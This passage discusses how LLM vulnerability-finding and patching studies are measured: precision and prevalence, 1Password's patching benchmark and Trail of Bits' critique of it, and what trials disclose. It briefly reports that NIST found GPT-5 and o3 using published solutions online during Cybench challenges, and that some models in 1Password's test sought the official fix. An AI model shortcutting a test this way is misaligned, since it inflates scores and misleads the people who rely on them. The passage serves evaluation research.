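Shahriar and colleagues measure a text's usefulness with a utility index, which is the rise in recall minus the rise in the false-positive rate. When both versions of a text raise recall, they use the better result, so chance alone tends to push the index up. The highest value was 3.6 points, close to the 3.33-point variation between runs on the smaller subset, so even the best results are hard to distinguish from noise. The index is also undefined when neither version raises recall, so a text that removes many false alarms but loses a few detections gets no score.

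### How rare flaws change the meaning of a score

Many test sets contain equal numbers of flawed and sound samples, but most changes to real software contain no security flaw. The share that do is called the prevalence, and precision depends heavily on it:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and one change in 100 is flawed. Among 10,000 changes, it flags 90 of the 100 flawed ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 585 alerts are real, a precision of about 15%. The next table shows how precision varies with prevalence for this reviewer and for one with a lower false-positive rate.

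| Share of changes with a flaw | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% |

Prevalence also affects what gaps in recall and false-positive rate mean in practice. Suppose a new prompt raises both rates by five points. It adds one false alarm for each extra detection when half the changes are flawed. If only one change in 100 is flawed, the same prompt finds five more flaws in 10,000 changes but raises 495 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra flaw. The almost equal gaps that Shahriar and colleagues measured would therefore be a poor trade-off for most teams.

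These false-positive rates were measured on patched functions, which closely resemble vulnerable ones, so reviewers may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code.

Precision alone is just as hard to interpret. Claude Code's 14% precision in Semgrep's trial could come from a good reviewer searching for rare flaws or a poor one searching for common ones. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many flaws the applications contained.

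### The dispute over 1Password's patching test

A public argument in 2026 shows how much a headline figure can depend on prompts and settings. It concerned models that fix flaws rather than find them, but the questions about measurement are the same.

In August, the password-manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, in which Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws. They chose flaws whose official fixes had required changes in several places. They varied the prompt and whether the agent made one attempt, used a validator to check and revise its patch, or explored freely.

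1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 attempts to patch security flaws. Each model made 20 attempts at each flaw for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. After excluding 400 attempts in which the model seemed to look for the official fix, 1Password rated 26.0% of the patches as complete and free of unwanted changes. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, and the remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

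Trail of Bits (2026), a security consultancy, called the benchmark misleading. Its main objections, which appear in Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, were that some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to test its work, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. The consultancy also calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

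The figures of 26% and 86% measure different things. A patch can block one exploit but leave the flaw open to others. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits describes its own figure as far too generous. That figure also covers about half as many patches as 1Password analysed.

Wrong guidance in some prompts lowered the share of good patches, but it explains only a small part of the low success rate. 1Password reports that 31% of patches were good when the guidance was correct and 15% when it was wrong, so more than two-thirds failed its standard even with correct guidance. The overall figure of 26% is an average over both kinds of prompt, and a different mixture could have moved it anywhere between 15% and 31%.

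The objection about reasoning effort is harder to assess because the test ran GPT-5.5 only at medium effort and Opus 4.8 only at high effort. Georgian's trial offers some evidence that effort matters, since Opus 4.8 found 35 flaws at high effort and 64 at maximum effort, but it ran each setting only once. 1Password replied that it had deliberately modelled plausible constraints on developers, including default settings and mistaken guidance, and acknowledged that these may have limited the results. Testing under such constraints is reasonable, but it answers a narrower question than whether models can fix complex flaws.

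The test also shows why researchers write down their hypotheses before they collect data. Mierczuk and colleagues state that they began in May expecting models to fail, or to introduce new flaws, more than 30% of the time. 1Password's web page, which has since been updated, gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67%. The first predicts poor performance and the second good, so the same data confirm one and refute the other. A dated public record of the plan would show which expectation came first.

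Both sides had an interest in the outcome. 1Password's paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme to fix open-source software, run with its partner Trail of Bits. Hussain (2026), who once worked at Trail of Bits, argues in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that 1Password's paper adopts the form of academic research without its standards. She points out that it claims there is very little earlier work, cites only 19 sources, and describes comments from three people in the industry as peer review. These are fair criticisms of the scholarship, but they don't show that the measurements are wrong.

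Wheeler also describes PatchBench, a broader test on C and C++ flaws. PatchBench includes safeguards against memorized fixes and checks that each patch removes the whole flaw and leaves the program working. Agents succeeded about half the time, and the best agent solved 59% of the tasks. Not all the flaws in the test were complex, so the result does not contradict 1Password's, but it is probably a better guide to patching in general.

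### What studies disclose

Readers could argue about 1Password's prompts because the company released its tools and all 6,480 patches. Less is public about other trials. The next table compares four of them, with the Echo entry based on Mitchell's account.

| | Semgrep (2025) | Echo, in Mitchell | Galea Curmi and Wilde | 1Password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Full text | Not given | Minimal and engineered versions compared | Nine for each flaw |
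| Models | Named, with agent versions | Named | Named, with agent software | Named |
| Reasoning effort | High for Codex, not stated for Claude Code | Not given | Differed between runs for a few configurations | Defaults, stated |
| Tools | Commands for both agents | One shared harness, not described | Open-source harness | Three ways of working |
| Runs | One, or three on three applications | Not given | Two | 20 per combination |
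| Cost | $114 for Claude Code, none for Codex | $22 to $303 per model | Per confirmed flaw | $2.11 and $2.81 per attempt |
| How they checked results | By hand | Validation, with automated exploit tests for severe issues | Working demonstrations | Grades from both models |

None of the three flaw-finding trials in the table used patched versions as controls, so none can give a false-positive rate. Shahriar and colleagues used patched versions as controls for C and C++. They also published their prompt templates, code and data, and the provider and first access date for each model. Access dates matter because a company can change a model without changing its name.

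David and Gervais ask for attempts, candidate findings and cost to accompany any reported success. An exact model identifier is useful too. In their own paper, it showed that a model they had labelled Claude Opus 4.7 was the much older Claude Opus 4.

Internet access is another part of the protocol that can change a result. NIST, the US standards agency, examined transcripts of models attempting the 40 security challenges in the Cybench benchmark. It found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution published online and one in which o3 did. The score alone would not have revealed this. 1Password dealt with the same problem by excluding attempts that sought the official fix, which were about 6% of its runs.

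Camarato and colleagues checked whether their own study, PromptAudit, and eight earlier ones had changed only the prompt while holding the data, the model's settings and the scoring fixed. They concluded that only PromptAudit had. This is probably too harsh on the earlier work, because they count Sclar's study among those that fell short, yet elsewhere cite it as showing the effect of changing the format alone.
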